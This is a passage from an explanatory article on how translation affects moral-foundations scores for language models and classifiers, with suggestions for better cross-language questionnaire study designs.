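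Translation probably doesn't fully explain the failure on loyalty. Mformer reached only .31 for loyalty on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which were originally in English. Llama 3.1, given Chinese instructions and no extra training, scored even lower on the untranslated news sentences, at .16. The human labels started from China's official "core socialist values," which Cheng and Hale's helpers matched to the moral foundations. When 202 native speakers wrote scenarios to illustrate each foundation, Mformer recognized loyalty in the translations with an F1 of .71, so loyalty can evidently remain recognizable after Google Translate when the writer makes it explicit.

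### Why short items are more vulnerable

The good results for posts may not hold for questionnaire items. A post that urges readers to stand with the troops because they sacrifice everything for freedom contains several signs of loyalty. If the Polish word for "sacrifice" has a different tone, the mention of troops still signals loyalty. The MFQ-1 item about showing a lack of loyalty depends on a single word, so a similar difference in that word could change the meaning of the whole item.

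A classifier also has an easier task than a respondent, because it has to recognize which concern a text is about rather than decide how strongly to agree with it. "It can never be right to kill a human being" and "killing is wrong in the vast majority of cases" both concern care, so a good classifier would give them the same label, but someone who accepts killing in self-defense would rate them very differently.

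Skórski's Polish classifiers had a further advantage because they learned from Polish text. If the translator always replaced "chastity" with a quaint word, the classifier could learn that this word signals purity. A model answering a questionnaire can't adjust this way, so its answers depend on the associations the word already has, including its quaintness.

### Better study designs

A dozen translations of a 36-item questionnaire would now cost almost nothing, since Skórski's translations of more than 50,000 posts cost about $200. But if they all came from the same program, they would share its tendencies. A mix of human translators and different programs would give a better estimate of how much the wording matters.

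Researchers can also report the score for each item instead of only the average. If a model's purity score is 0.3 points higher in Arabic, all six items may be 0.3 points higher, or one item may be 1.8 points higher and the rest unchanged. An increase in only one item would point to a badly matched word. An increase in all six could reflect the training text, the answer options or a general tendency toward high ratings, so it does not prove a difference in values.

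Bilingual people could help identify the word responsible for a difference in scores by rating how religious, old-fashioned or forceful each version of an item sounds. Researchers could then check whether the items that differ most in tone also differ most in score. They could also ask the model for the same kind of ratings to see whether it associates the words with the same things as speakers do, which a fair comparison with people requires. The raters' knowledge of English could still hide some differences. No study of models and moral questionnaires appears to have collected such ratings yet.

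Items that native speakers write, like the scenarios from the 202 Chinese participants, avoid translation. They can show whether a model interprets loyalty or authority as Chinese people do, but not whether it gives loyalty more weight in Chinese than in English, because the Chinese and English items would describe different acts. A researcher could use translated items to compare languages and native items to check whether the model's answers in each language make sense to the people who speak it.
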